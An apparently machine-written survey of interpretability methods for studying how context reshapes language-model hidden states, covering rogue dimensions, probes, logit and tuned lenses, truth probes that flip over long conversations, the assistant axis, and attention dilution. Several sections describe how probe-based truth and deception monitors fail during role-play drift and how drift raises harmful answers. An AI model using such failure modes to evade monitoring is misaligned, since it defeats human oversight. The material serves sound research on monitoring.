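In real models, a few dimensions can account for most of the cosine similarity between hidden states. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) call these "rogue dimensions" in *All Bark and No Bite*. They computed the cosine similarity of 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia in four models with 768-dimensional hidden states, and split the average into the contribution of each dimension. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average similarity was 0.885, and three dimensions contributed 97 per cent of it. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single dimension contributed 99.6 per cent.

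The rogue dimensions can change the order of the similarities as well as their size, because their values are large and also vary a lot between tokens. If a dimension had the same large value for every token, it would push all similarities towards 1 but leave their order almost unchanged. After one dimension was removed from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities between token pairs explained less than 5 per cent of the variance in the original ones. After three dimensions were removed from the last layer of GPT-2, they explained 23 per cent.

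The models' predictions depended much less on these dimensions than cosine similarity did. Timkey and van Schijndel set each dimension to zero in turn and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect. In BERT, the mismatch between a dimension's effect on similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller. Comparing two contexts with raw cosine similarity may therefore measure a part of the vector that hardly affects the output.

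The rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for pairs elsewhere. So if the model processes a question alone without a start token, the hidden state of the question's first word will differ greatly from its hidden state when any article precedes the question.

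Standardisation corrects for dominant dimensions. For each dimension, the researcher calculates the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ over a large sample of tokens from the same layer, and replaces each entry xᵢ with

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Suppose the first dimension in the example has a mean of 90 and a standard deviation of 10, and the other two have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Standardizing turns the vectors into (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which have a similarity of 0.5. The first dimension still affects the similarity, but it no longer outweighs the other two.

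Timkey and van Schijndel tested standardisation on 4,577 word pairs that people had rated for similarity. It brought the models' similarities closer to the ratings in almost every layer; the exceptions were early layers of BERT. With standardisation, the last layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones, whereas earlier studies using raw cosine similarity had concluded that late layers lose much of a word's meaning.

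Both conditions need to be standardised with the same means and standard deviations. Standardising each condition separately removes any shift that the context caused in all questions alike, because it subtracts each condition's own mean. The sample used to calculate these statistics must also be large, since with only two vectors, the standardised versions always point in opposite directions.

The problem also affects newer decoder-only models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that two outlier dimensions appear in layer 4 of Pythia 12B and dominate the variation in the hidden states from that layer on.

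### Principal components and similarity matrices

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a large set of hidden states, such as those of 1,000 questions, subtracts their mean, and finds the direction along which they vary most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at a right angle to the first, and so on. Researchers often plot the hidden states along the first two of these directions, called principal components, and look for clusters.

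Such a plot can hide a distinction that the model makes. In *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) recorded the last-token hidden states in layer 13 of Llama-3.2-1B for phrases from film reviews. Positive and negative phrases separated along the third principal component when the prompt contained no examples, and along the first when it contained four labelled examples. A plot of only the first two components would have suggested that the examples created the distinction, when they had made an existing one more prominent.

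If a researcher runs PCA on both conditions together, the first component may just separate "with passage" from "without passage". If they run it on each condition separately, the axes of the two plots represent different directions in hidden-state space.

PCA can also show how many directions a set of hidden states occupies. With λᵢ for the variance along component i, Hosseini and colleagues calculate the effective dimensionality as (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ². Two components with equal variance give 2, while variances of 8 and 1 give about 1.25. In the grid experiment, a long context lowered this value by 1.37 standard deviations. They calculated it for seven consecutive tokens, which can span at most six dimensions after centring, so it describes the path through a few words rather than everything the model represents about the grid. (A related measure for such grids, Dirichlet energy, shows whether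 neighbouring words have similar hidden states.)

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares the relations among hidden states. Suppose a researcher has four questions about the capitals and populations of France and Peru. The researcher computes the similarity between the hidden states for every pair of questions, first with each question alone and then with each question after the same passage.

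| | Capital of Peru | Population of France | Population of Peru |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | 0.5 → 0.8 | 0.8 → 0.5 | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Capital of Peru | | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.8 → 0.5 |
| Population of France | | | 0.5 → 0.8 |

Next, the researcher builds a hypothesis matrix, in this example with 1 for pairs of questions that ask for the same kind of fact and 0 for all others, and correlates it with the measured similarities. Adding the passage raises the correlation from −0.11 to 0.92. For a matrix with 1 for pairs about the same country, the correlation falls from 0.92 to −0.11, which shows that the passage has regrouped the questions by kind of fact.

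RSA can miss a large change if it affects all questions equally. When a passage adds the same vector to all four hidden states, the distances between them stay the same, so an RSA based on those distances shows no change.

Yousefi, Betthauser and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding In-Context Learning*, applied RSA to Llama-2 70B and Vicuna 13B. Their 256 prompts listed points on a straight line, such as (0.86, 22.2) and (0.44, 13.8), and asked for y at a new x, such as 0.49, where the answer is 14.8. Their hypothesis matrix had a 1 wherever two prompts described lines with the same slope. As the number of points grew from two to eight, the models' errors fell, and the standardised hidden states matched this matrix better in four of the five layers they examined.

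The exception was the first layer. Hidden states there are closest to the tokens themselves, so the prompts' shared digits alone are unlikely to explain the result. However, Yousefi and colleagues combined the hidden states of all tokens in a prompt into one vector by taking the largest value in each dimension. The vector for eight points therefore covers more text than the vector for two, and the extra points may have contributed directly to the result. A researcher would have to compare the same token in every prompt, such as the last one, to find out whether context changed how the model processed the question itself.

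### Probes and projections

A probe tests whether a property can be read from a hidden state h. The simplest kind, logistic regression, learns a vector w and a number b, and turns w · h + b into a probability. Yousefi and colleagues trained such probes to identify which of eight slopes a prompt described. The probes' accuracy on prompts held back from training rose with the number of points, again in every layer but the first.

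A probe may rely on an accidental feature of its training texts, or pick up information that the model never uses. Testing it on questions and passages that did not appear in training guards against the first problem. Training a second probe on randomly reassigned labels shows how much of the original probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. A researcher has to alter the hidden state and observe the output to find out whether the model uses the information.

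A probe trained on questions asked alone may fail when the same questions follow a passage. The information may have disappeared, or it may now lie along a different direction. Training a new probe on the hidden states after the passage can distinguish these cases, because the new probe will succeed if the information has only moved. The same ambiguity arises when researchers use probes to track which statements a model represents as true as a conversation proceeds.

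Projection measures how far a hidden state lies in a chosen direction, instead of assigning it to a class. The researcher chooses a vector u of length 1, such as the difference between the average hidden states for questions about capitals and questions about populations, scaled to that length. The projection of a hidden state h is then u · h. It doesn't change when the hidden state moves at a right angle to u. For example, with u = (1, 0, 0), the vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 9, 5) both have a projection of 2. The projection can also increase just because the hidden state has become longer.

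### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens converts a hidden state from an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next token. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix right away, as if the remaining layers added nothing:

LogitLens(h) = Norm(h) W_U

If the prompt ends with "The capital of Australia is", the lens can show in which layer "Canberra" becomes more probable than "Sydney", and whether the article on Sydney delays this.

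The logit lens works better on some models than on others. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the current input token, rather than a plausible next token, in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically favoured some tokens. In most layers, its predictions averaged over many texts differed from the final layer's averaged predictions by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. By comparison, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by 0.0068 bits.

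One reason is that later layers don't add zero on average, so skipping them leaves out a constant that the unembedding matrix expects. Another is that the hidden states gradually change how they encode information from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix A and vector b for each layer ℓ:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)

Belrose and colleagues kept the model fixed and trained A and b to reproduce the final layer's probabilities, using 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Because the target was the model's own prediction and not the correct next token, training did not reward the lens for learning information beyond what the model had learned. The lens's predictions were more accurate than the logit lens's in models of up to 20 billion parameters. Removing the directions that most influenced the lens also tended to change the model's output more than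 usual, which suggests that the lens and the model rely on similar features.

A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, so researchers may not need to train a new lens for every fine-tuned version. In prompt injection, text in the prompt tries to override the original instructions. Belrose and colleagues could often detect this almost perfectly from the sequence of predictions across layers.

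If the tuned lens shows "Canberra" at an early layer, a linear transformation of that layer's hidden state can predict the final answer, but the model may still need its later layers to produce it. Both lenses show only what a hidden state implies about the next token, so they may not reveal information in the hidden state at "capital" that the model will use five words later.

### From the current word to the next

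The hidden state at each position starts as the embedding of the current token and must end as a prediction of the next one. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, used the logit lens to find where this change happens. They ran Gemma-2-2B on 1,000 sequences from Wikipedia articles. After each of the model's 26 layers, they checked whether the lens's five most likely tokens included the current token or the next token in the text.

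The hidden states resembled the current token in the early layers and the next token in the late ones, with the transition around layer 17. One example used the text "musical chord into the intensities of its", from an article on the Fourier transform. At "chord", the lens showed "chord" in layers 0 to 6 and "into" from layer 18 on. At "musical", the late layers gave "instrument", a sensible continuation, although the next word in the text was "chord". Some layers in between produced fragments of computer code such as "AddTagHelper".

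The nonsense in the middle only shows that those hidden states don't resemble any token's output vector. They may still contain information, since the logit lens is known to fail in such cases. Lys and colleagues therefore also used cosine similarity and projection. For each position, they drew a line from the current token's embedding to the next token's and measured how far along it the hidden state lay, with 0 for the current token and 1 for the next. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B went through a similar transition, though at different depths.

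Lys and colleagues' decoding method depends on the model using the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, which they note is uncommon above 70 billion parameters. The direction of the change is also expected, since the architecture fixes the starting point and training fixes the end. Their results add the depth at which the change happens, and show that different tokens in the same text can make the transition in different layers.

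If the Sydney article changes the hidden state at "capital" in layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, it has probably changed how the model represents that word. A difference in layer 24 may mean only that the model predicts a different next word. A plot of the distance by layer therefore measures somewhat different things in the early and late layers.

### What examples change in a query

Cho and colleagues used several of these measures to study how examples in a prompt affect a model's processing of the query that follows them. Given only "Donald Trump, label:", a model may answer "President" when the researcher wanted "Male". They propose that the hidden state at the last token contains information relevant to many possible tasks, and that examples remove the information irrelevant to the intended one.

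To test this, they first looked for the task-relevant part directly. They inserted a filter at the last token in one layer of a model and trained it on 2,048 prompts without examples to make the model produce the correct labels. The filter multiplied the hidden state by two narrow matrices, so that only a few directions could pass through. In Llama-3.2-1B, whose hidden states have 2,048 dimensions, a filter that passed at most two directions clearly improved accuracy on a film-review task, where the model alone had labelled 4.5 per cent of prompts correctly.

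The filter removes information, but its second matrix evidently also translates information into particular output words. Cho and colleagues trained the filter to answer "positive" and "negative", then retrained only the second matrix to answer "A" and "B", and the filter reached 84 per cent accuracy. The improvement shows, much as a successful probe would, that the hidden state already contained the sentiment of the review, but some of the improvement comes from this translation.

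They then recorded the last-token hidden states in the unmodified model and calculated two quantities. *Eccentricity* is the share of the variance along the first principal component. *Covariance flux* is the total variance of the hidden states after they pass through the trained filter, divided by their total variance before. Both rose in the later layers as the number of examples increased. On the film-review task, eccentricity fell at first and then rose to about 60 per cent. Covariance flux levelled off at about the same number of examples as accuracy did.

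Different prompts gave a more complicated picture. The accuracies here are averages over six classification tasks for Llama-3.2-1B.

| Prompt before the query | Accuracy | Eccentricity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | Low |
| Instruction that lists the labels | 24% | Almost the same as with nothing |
| Eight examples | 71% | High |
| Eight examples with random labels | 64% | Lower than with correct labels |
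| Eight examples, none with the query's label | 15% | Higher than with ordinary examples |

An instruction improved accuracy without concentrating the hidden states, so it must work in some way that these measures don't capture. Examples that left out the correct label concentrated the hidden states most, but accuracy was poor. Cho and colleagues suggest that such examples specify too narrow a task, so the model discards information it needs for the missing label.

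The word "removal" may also be too strong. Both measures are ratios, and a ratio can rise because the task-relevant part grows. If the relevant variance rises from 1 to 9 while the rest stays at 9, the relevant share rises from 10 to 50 per cent, although nothing has disappeared. Cho and colleagues themselves describe the attention heads responsible as amplifying task-related information, which makes the rest relatively smaller. In one such head, the last token attended mostly to sentiment words in the query, not to the examples.

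They identified these heads by removing each in turn and measuring the fall in covariance flux. Removing all of these heads from Llama-3.2-1B lowered average accuracy with eight examples from 71 to 55 per cent, while removing the same number of random heads lowered it only to 67 per cent. When the examples didn't include the correct label, removing these heads lowered accuracy from 15 to 1 per cent, and removing random heads lowered it to 11 per cent. These results are better evidence that the heads contribute to the answer than the two ratios are. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, however, the difference between removing these heads and removing random ones was small enough to be chance when the examples were ordinary.

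The account also fails for some tasks. When the task was to name a country's capital, no filter of any size improved on the model without examples. Cho and colleagues explain that every country has a different capital, so the model can't discard what distinguishes one country from another. A filter did help when the task was to name a person's profession, which many people share. Hosseini and colleagues also tested the capitals task with Gemma-2-27B. With more examples, the path of the hidden states became steadily straighter at the formatting between question and answer, but its straightness did not change at the answers, even though the study included only prompts that the model answered correctly.

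## How represented facts and roles shift over a conversation

Researchers usually train truth probes on short prompts, such as a single question with its answer. A probe that monitors a chatbot also has to work many turns into a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight chat model from Google. After a few turns on certain subjects, their probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones.

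### How the probe scores an answer

Lampinen and colleagues had a language model draft yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true. They filtered the results by hand. "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often, so a probe couldn't succeed just by telling the two words apart. Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", should have the same answer in any conversation. Other questions were specific to the subject of one conversation. For a conversation about the model's consciousness, one such question was "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

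They ran the model on every question twice, once with "Yes" already filled in as its answer and once with "No", and saved the hidden state at the answer token. This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not give. They then trained a logistic regression on 90 per cent of the generic questions to separate true answers from false ones, and kept the rest for testing. For question q and answer a, the regression gives a score φ(q, a) = w · h + b, which is higher the more factual the answer appears. With a⁺ for the true answer and a⁻ for the false one, the margin is

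margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Suppose the probe scores the true answer to a question at 2 and the false answer at −1. The question then adds 3 to the margin. If the scores after a conversation are −1.5 and 0.5, the question adds −2, because the probe now scores the false answer higher than the true one.

The constant b cancels in the subtraction, and so does anything that a conversation adds equally to both answers. This matters because the conversation about consciousness lowered the scores of both true and false answers. The margin is a sum whose size depends on the number of questions, so its sign and its change over a conversation are easier to interpret.

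### Opposite day

In a warm-up experiment, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for reversed answers. The prompt then includes two such answers, for example that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin on held-out science questions shrank after the announcement and turned negative after the examples. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction for ethics in the same way, and it also flipped. Their results with Qwen3 14B were similar but noisier.

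The model still represented the astronomical facts, but the probe had probably learned to recognise the answer expected of the model, which is normally also the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the probe's training data, still labelled by the real facts. A direction that tracked only the expected answer would misclassify about half of these training examples. They used this more robust probe for the main experiments.

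### Which facts flip

Lampinen and colleagues replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One was a published conversation about a model's consciousness. In the other, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. In both, the margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's subject.

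The model's own answers changed too. The table gives the percentage it answered correctly, where guessing would score 50.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

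The model scored 0 per cent on the chakra questions because it gave the answer that matched the conversation every time. Confusion would have left it near 50 per cent. Its score on the consciousness questions fell less, from 86.4 to 36.4 per cent. Those figures match 19 and 8 correct answers out of 22, so the number of questions may be small. The "true" answers about consciousness are also more open to dispute, which is partly why Lampinen and colleagues included the chakra questions.

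The flip appears in the first layers where a probe can reliably read factuality, and it persists through the later layers. The main text puts its onset about a third of the way through the model, and an appendix puts it at layers 24 to 26. Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer for their main results partly by how well the probe classified generic questions in the conversation under study, which favours layers where those questions stay stable. But the order of the conditions was the same in every layer they examined, so it did not depend on this choice.

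They then varied the text and the model:

- When they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's side as closely as possible, the margin flipped in a similar way.
- In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was.
- After a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model with the same name as Gemma had a somewhat larger effect, but still a much smaller one than the conversations.
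- The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed a similar but weaker flip, and the 4-billion-parameter version little change. The small model may simply make less use of a long context.

In another test, they added a turn to the chakras conversation in which the user announces an evaluation and the chatbot criticises its earlier replies. The margin on the chakra questions moved most of the way back towards zero but stayed negative. Unexpectedly, the margin on generic questions fell, although the model still answered 94.8 per cent of them correctly.

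### Belief, role or a misread direction

Lampinen and colleagues prefer to say that the model plays a role suggested by the conversation, and that its hidden states reorganise to fit that role. The swings in the argument script count against the idea that the conversation changed the model's beliefs, because beliefs would not normally reverse with every change of speaker. The partial recovery after the self-criticism supports the role-playing interpretation, since the new turn gives the model a different part to play.

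Their other two arguments are weaker. One is that replayed and self-generated conversations have similar effects. But a transformer's hidden states depend only on the tokens in its context, whoever wrote them, so any explanation based on the content of the conversation predicts the same result. They also infer from the stories' weak effect that the model has to play a part itself. But the stories differed from the conversations in subject as well as in form. A fairer test would put the same chakra claims into a story and into a chatbot's replies.

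A third possibility is that the probe measures whether an answer fits what the current speaker would say, not whether it is true. A speaker who believes in chakras still knows that sound can't cross a vacuum, so such a probe would keep its margin on generic facts and flip on chakras, as this one did. Training on opposite day rules out a probe whose output flips under an explicit instruction to lie, but not one that tracks what the speaker would say. This explanation is compatible with role play. Some other direction in the hidden states may still mark the chakra claims as false, but Lampinen and colleagues did not train a new probe inside the conversations to look for it.

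Two later studies suggest that such a direction can persist during role play, at least when a short prompt sets the role. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 answers from three models, including Gemma 3 27B. The models answered both as ordinary assistants and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers placed the true answer and the character's false answer after the same character prompt, so that a probe couldn't use the prompt to distinguish them. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed.

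They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In one, a prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to choose between "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. In the other two, the false answer was more probable or matched a character's private belief. Every earlier probe failed at least one test. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts with some answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three and was the best at separating true from false answers under role play. So in these models, a linear direction can track the facts that the ordinary assistant would state, even when the character denies them.

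In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play people from the past, such as Darwin. They compared false statements the person would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. For all 15 characters, a truth probe gave higher scores to the statements the person would have believed, but these scores were still well below those of true statements. Even after the model was fine-tuned on a character's answers, the scores moved only 5 per cent of the way from the model's average for false statements to its average for true ones. Fine-tuning that made a model broadly malicious moved the scores of false statements about historical atrocities 28 per cent of the way.

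These results seem to conflict with the full reversal in Gemma. Sturgeon and colleagues put their statements in the user's turn, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read the model's own answers. This difference is probably not the whole explanation, because scoring the statements in the assistant's turn did not change the results much. The studies also used different models, and a prompt that names a character gives a model much less to continue than several turns in which it has already defended the claims.

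### Moving away from the assistant role

If role play causes the flip, measuring the role directly should help. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues did this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, asked the same 240 questions in every role, and averaged the hidden states over the reply tokens. The assistant axis is the average for the model's default behaviour minus the average for the roles. A high projection on it means the model is close to its usual assistant role.

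They then had other language models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations of each kind. The replies stayed near the assistant end of the axis when the user wanted help with code or writing. They moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, like the consciousness conversation.

The latest user message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the position of the next reply, but only 10 per cent of the variance in the change in position from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message. That fits the rapid swings in the argument script, though one can also tell from a message in a therapy conversation what kind of conversation came before it.

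The drift has some bearing on safety. Lu and colleagues started conversations with a role prompt and then asked a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model gave a harmful answer to the question, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, since the model gave more harmful answers as a "demon" than as an "angel", though the two lie about equally far from the assistant.

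To limit the drift, they used a method called activation capping, which changes a hidden state h only if its projection on the axis v falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If v has length 1, the threshold is 3 and the projection is 1, the minimum is −2, so the method adds 2v and raises the projection to 3. If the projection is already 5, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Capping in several layers reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that assign a malicious role, without lowering scores on four capability tests.

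Lu and colleagues measured the assistant axis and Lampinen and colleagues measured factuality, but neither group measured both. Projecting the hidden states from the chakras conversation onto the assistant axis at each turn would show whether the model's representation of the facts flips when it leaves its assistant role, or whether it can accept the claims while staying in that role.

### Gradual evidence and sudden change

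Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied similar changes through models' answers, mostly in models whose hidden states are not public. They asked for a model's position, let it debate or read, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7 per cent of its stated positions. After reading long political texts, GPT-5 changed 13.5 per cent and Grok 4 changed 27.2 per cent. Debate may have more influence because the model takes part in it, as in the conversations that flipped Gemma's margin, but the two tests also used different questions.

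Removing the sentences most closely related to a survey question had no consistent effect on the shift. Geng and colleagues suggest that a text's overall framing matters more than particular facts. They also had models choose an action that implied a position, and the results did not always match those for stated positions. After debate, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9 per cent of its stated positions but 40.0 per cent of its actions. A probe that matches a model's stated positions may therefore fail to predict its actions.

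Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a formula for how such changes build up. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers from a character, such as a narcissist, and measured the probability that its next answer would match the character. They treat the examples as evidence and steering as a change in the model's starting assumption:

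log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here N is the number of examples, m is the strength of the steering, and b reflects how unlikely the character is at the start. The exponent makes each new example count for less than the one before. With b = −4, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering, the probability of a matching answer is 2 per cent without examples, 12 per cent after 4, 50 per cent after 16 and 88 per cent after 36. Steadily accumulating evidence can thus change behaviour fairly suddenly. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds reduces the number of examples needed to reach 50 per cent from 16 to 9. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities on data that Bigelow and colleagues had not used to fit it.

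The formula describes averages over many prompts in which every example supports the same character. It could explain the swings in the argument script only if a change of speaker counted as stronger evidence than everything said before. It also assumes that steering pushes in the same direction whatever the context, and Lampinen and colleagues found an exception. In an empty context, steering along a direction they identified at the token before the answer made Gemma more likely to say "Yes". After the chakras conversation, the same steering made Gemma more likely to say "No" to questions about chakras. It still worked as expected after the consciousness conversation, so a steering method that works in one long conversation may fail in another.

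### Probes as monitors

Suppose a company runs a monitor that interrupts a chatbot when a probe scores its claims as false. With the probe from these experiments, the monitor would work at the start of the chakras conversation but fail by the end, when the false claims score higher than the true ones. Testing it partway through would reveal the problem only if the questions concerned the subject of the conversation, because the probe still classifies general knowledge questions correctly.

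The same problem affects contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method that looks for a direction that gives consistent answers to yes/no questions. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90 per cent of the generic questions correctly in an empty context. After a long conversation, many of the directions from these runs did worse than chance even on generic questions.

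In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) give a more general reason to expect trouble. In the models they studied, the hidden states of the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current one. Some of this is automatic, since 500 vectors span many dimensions, but hidden states also became more complex as the text went on. Sparse autoencoders, which are widely used to break hidden states into interpretable features, implicitly treat each token's features as independent of those of earlier tokens.

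Lubana and colleagues' alternative splits a hidden state into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new. In chats with Gemma-2-2B, the predictable part separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. But the test used only the first 350 tokens of each chat, and most of these excerpts contained a single exchange, so the assistant's tokens usually came after the user's. Longer chats would show whether the method tracks who is speaking or just the position in the text.

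There is little evidence about long conversations. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few, because each needs its own questions, and they have not identified the mechanism behind the flip. They also note that asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing. Newer test sets include much longer contexts. One in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of deception probes, has a median length of 54,354 tokens. In some of the study's cases, Gemma 3 27B answers a factual question, analyses a long passage, and then says whether its first answer was a lie.

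A monitor could also copy a claim out of the conversation and score it in an empty context, where the probe is more reliable. This would work for a claim about chakras or astronomy, but not for "I have already deleted the file", which nobody can check without knowing what happened earlier in the conversation.

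## Measuring where attention moves when the context changes

Hidden states can show that a conversation changed how a model processes a claim, but not which part of the conversation caused the change. In the chakras conversation, the flip might depend on the user's questions, the chatbot's earlier replies, or both. Attention weights can narrow this down. But a researcher first has to reduce thousands of weights to a few numbers, and some common methods show a shift even when only the length of the text has changed.

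### Total weight, average weight, ratios and entropy

Suppose that at the last token before a model's answer, one head divides its weight like this:

| Span | Tokens | Total weight | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| User's first message | 20 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Chatbot's reply | 80 | 0.20 | 0.0025 |
| User's question | 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The total weight on a span is the share of the head's mixture that comes from it. The head draws more in total on the reply than on the first message. But the reply is four times as long, and its average weight per token is 0.0025, compared with 0.005 for the message. The ratio between two spans is one average divided by the other, here 0.005 / 0.0025 = 2.

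Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its weight:

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ ln aᵢⱼ

The entropy H of a head's attention weights is 0 when one token gets all the weight and ln n when n tokens share it equally, so e^H gives the equivalent number of equally weighted tokens. Entropy doesn't show which tokens get the weight. If a head moves all its weight from one word in the message to one word in the reply, the entropy is 0 both before and after.

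### What averaging over heads and layers hides

Each of these measures describes one head at one reading position, and researchers often average them over all heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. If one of them raises its weight on the user's message from 0.1 to 0.8 and the others stay the same, the average rises by only 0.0007. Shifts in opposite directions also cancel out. An average over layers can hide a shift that happens in only a few layers.

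Some researchers instead take the highest weight that any head gives to each token. This keeps a single strong head visible, but the combined weights no longer sum to 1, and a token's maximum may come from different heads in the two contexts.

Keeping all heads separate avoids these problems but produces more false positives. If a researcher tests 1,024 heads for a shift at the 1 per cent significance level, about ten will pass by chance. It is therefore safer to select heads on one set of texts and measure the shift on another.

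### Softmax dilution

Because attention weights sum to 1, every added token takes some weight from the others, even if their scores stay the same. *LaPA²* (2025) defines attention dilution as this loss of weight on a fixed-length passage as the whole text grows. For example, if all tokens score the same, a 50-token system prompt's share of the weight falls from 50 per cent in a text of 100 tokens to 5 per cent in a text of 1,000.

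A token that stands out also loses attention weight as the context grows. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 4 and all others have a score of 0. Its weight is e⁴ / (e⁴ + 99) = 54.6 / 153.6 = 0.355 among 99 other tokens and 54.6 / 1,053.6 = 0.052 among 999.

| Measure | 99 other tokens | 999 other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the relevant token | 4 | 4 |
| Its weight | 0.355 | 0.052 |
| Its weight ÷ average over the whole prompt | 35.5 | 51.8 |
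| Its weight ÷ average over the other tokens | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| Entropy | 3.61 | 6.75 |

The average weight over the whole prompt is 1 divided by the number of tokens, so it falls tenfold, while the relevant token's weight falls only about sevenfold. The ratio of the relevant token's weight to the average therefore rises. A researcher would conclude from this ratio that the head's attention had moved towards the relevant token, but from the weight alone that it had moved away, although no score has changed. Judged by entropy, the head appears to go from attending to about 37 tokens to attending to about 856. Dividing the entropy by its maximum, ln n, doesn't remove the effect, because the result still rises from 0.78 to 0.98.

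A relevant token's weight stays constant only if its score advantage grows with the logarithm of the text's length, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains. In the example, the score would have to rise from 4 to 6.3. A longer text is also more likely to contain an irrelevant token that scores high by coincidence. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses α-entmax, a replacement for softmax that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. If a few tokens score high and all others score equally low, the high-scoring ones then keep their weight in a text of any length.

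Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured how attention is diluted as the context grows in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it to read a collection of documents and name the one that answers a question. On questions from the MS MARCO dataset, its accuracy was 95.8 per cent with 500 documents and 0.2 per cent with 10,000, or about a million tokens. As the collection grew, the right document's share of the attention output in layer 19 fell from 0.91 to 0.01.

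They also ranked the documents by their raw scores, before the softmax. At every collection size, individual heads ranked the right document first more often than the model identified it. Some heads' scores therefore still contained information about the right document when the model's answers had become almost useless. But the ranking by raw scores also got worse as the collection grew, so dilution can't explain the whole decline.

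Multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the number of documents improved accuracy. In the toy example's longer text, the same kind of correction would raise the score from 4 to 6 and the weight from 0.052 to 0.29. Combining this scaling with a method that limits attention at some layers to selected documents raised accuracy with 10,000 documents to 20.0 per cent, close to the 20.2 per cent of a conventional search model built on the same base model.

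*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that dilution need not change a layer's output. If the added tokens contribute almost nothing, the head's output vector becomes shorter but keeps its direction, and normalisation can restore its length. In the document experiment, however, the output stayed about the same size while the right document's share of it fell sharply, so other documents had taken its place.

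### Separating a shift from a longer text

Raw scores show whether a head's preference has changed, but only relative to each other, because adding the same number to every score leaves all the weights as they were. A researcher who saved only the weights can still recover the differences:

sᵢⱼ − sᵢₖ = ln(aᵢⱼ / aᵢₖ)

In the example, ln(0.355 / 0.0065) gives the original difference of 4. This works for a single head but not for weights averaged over several heads.

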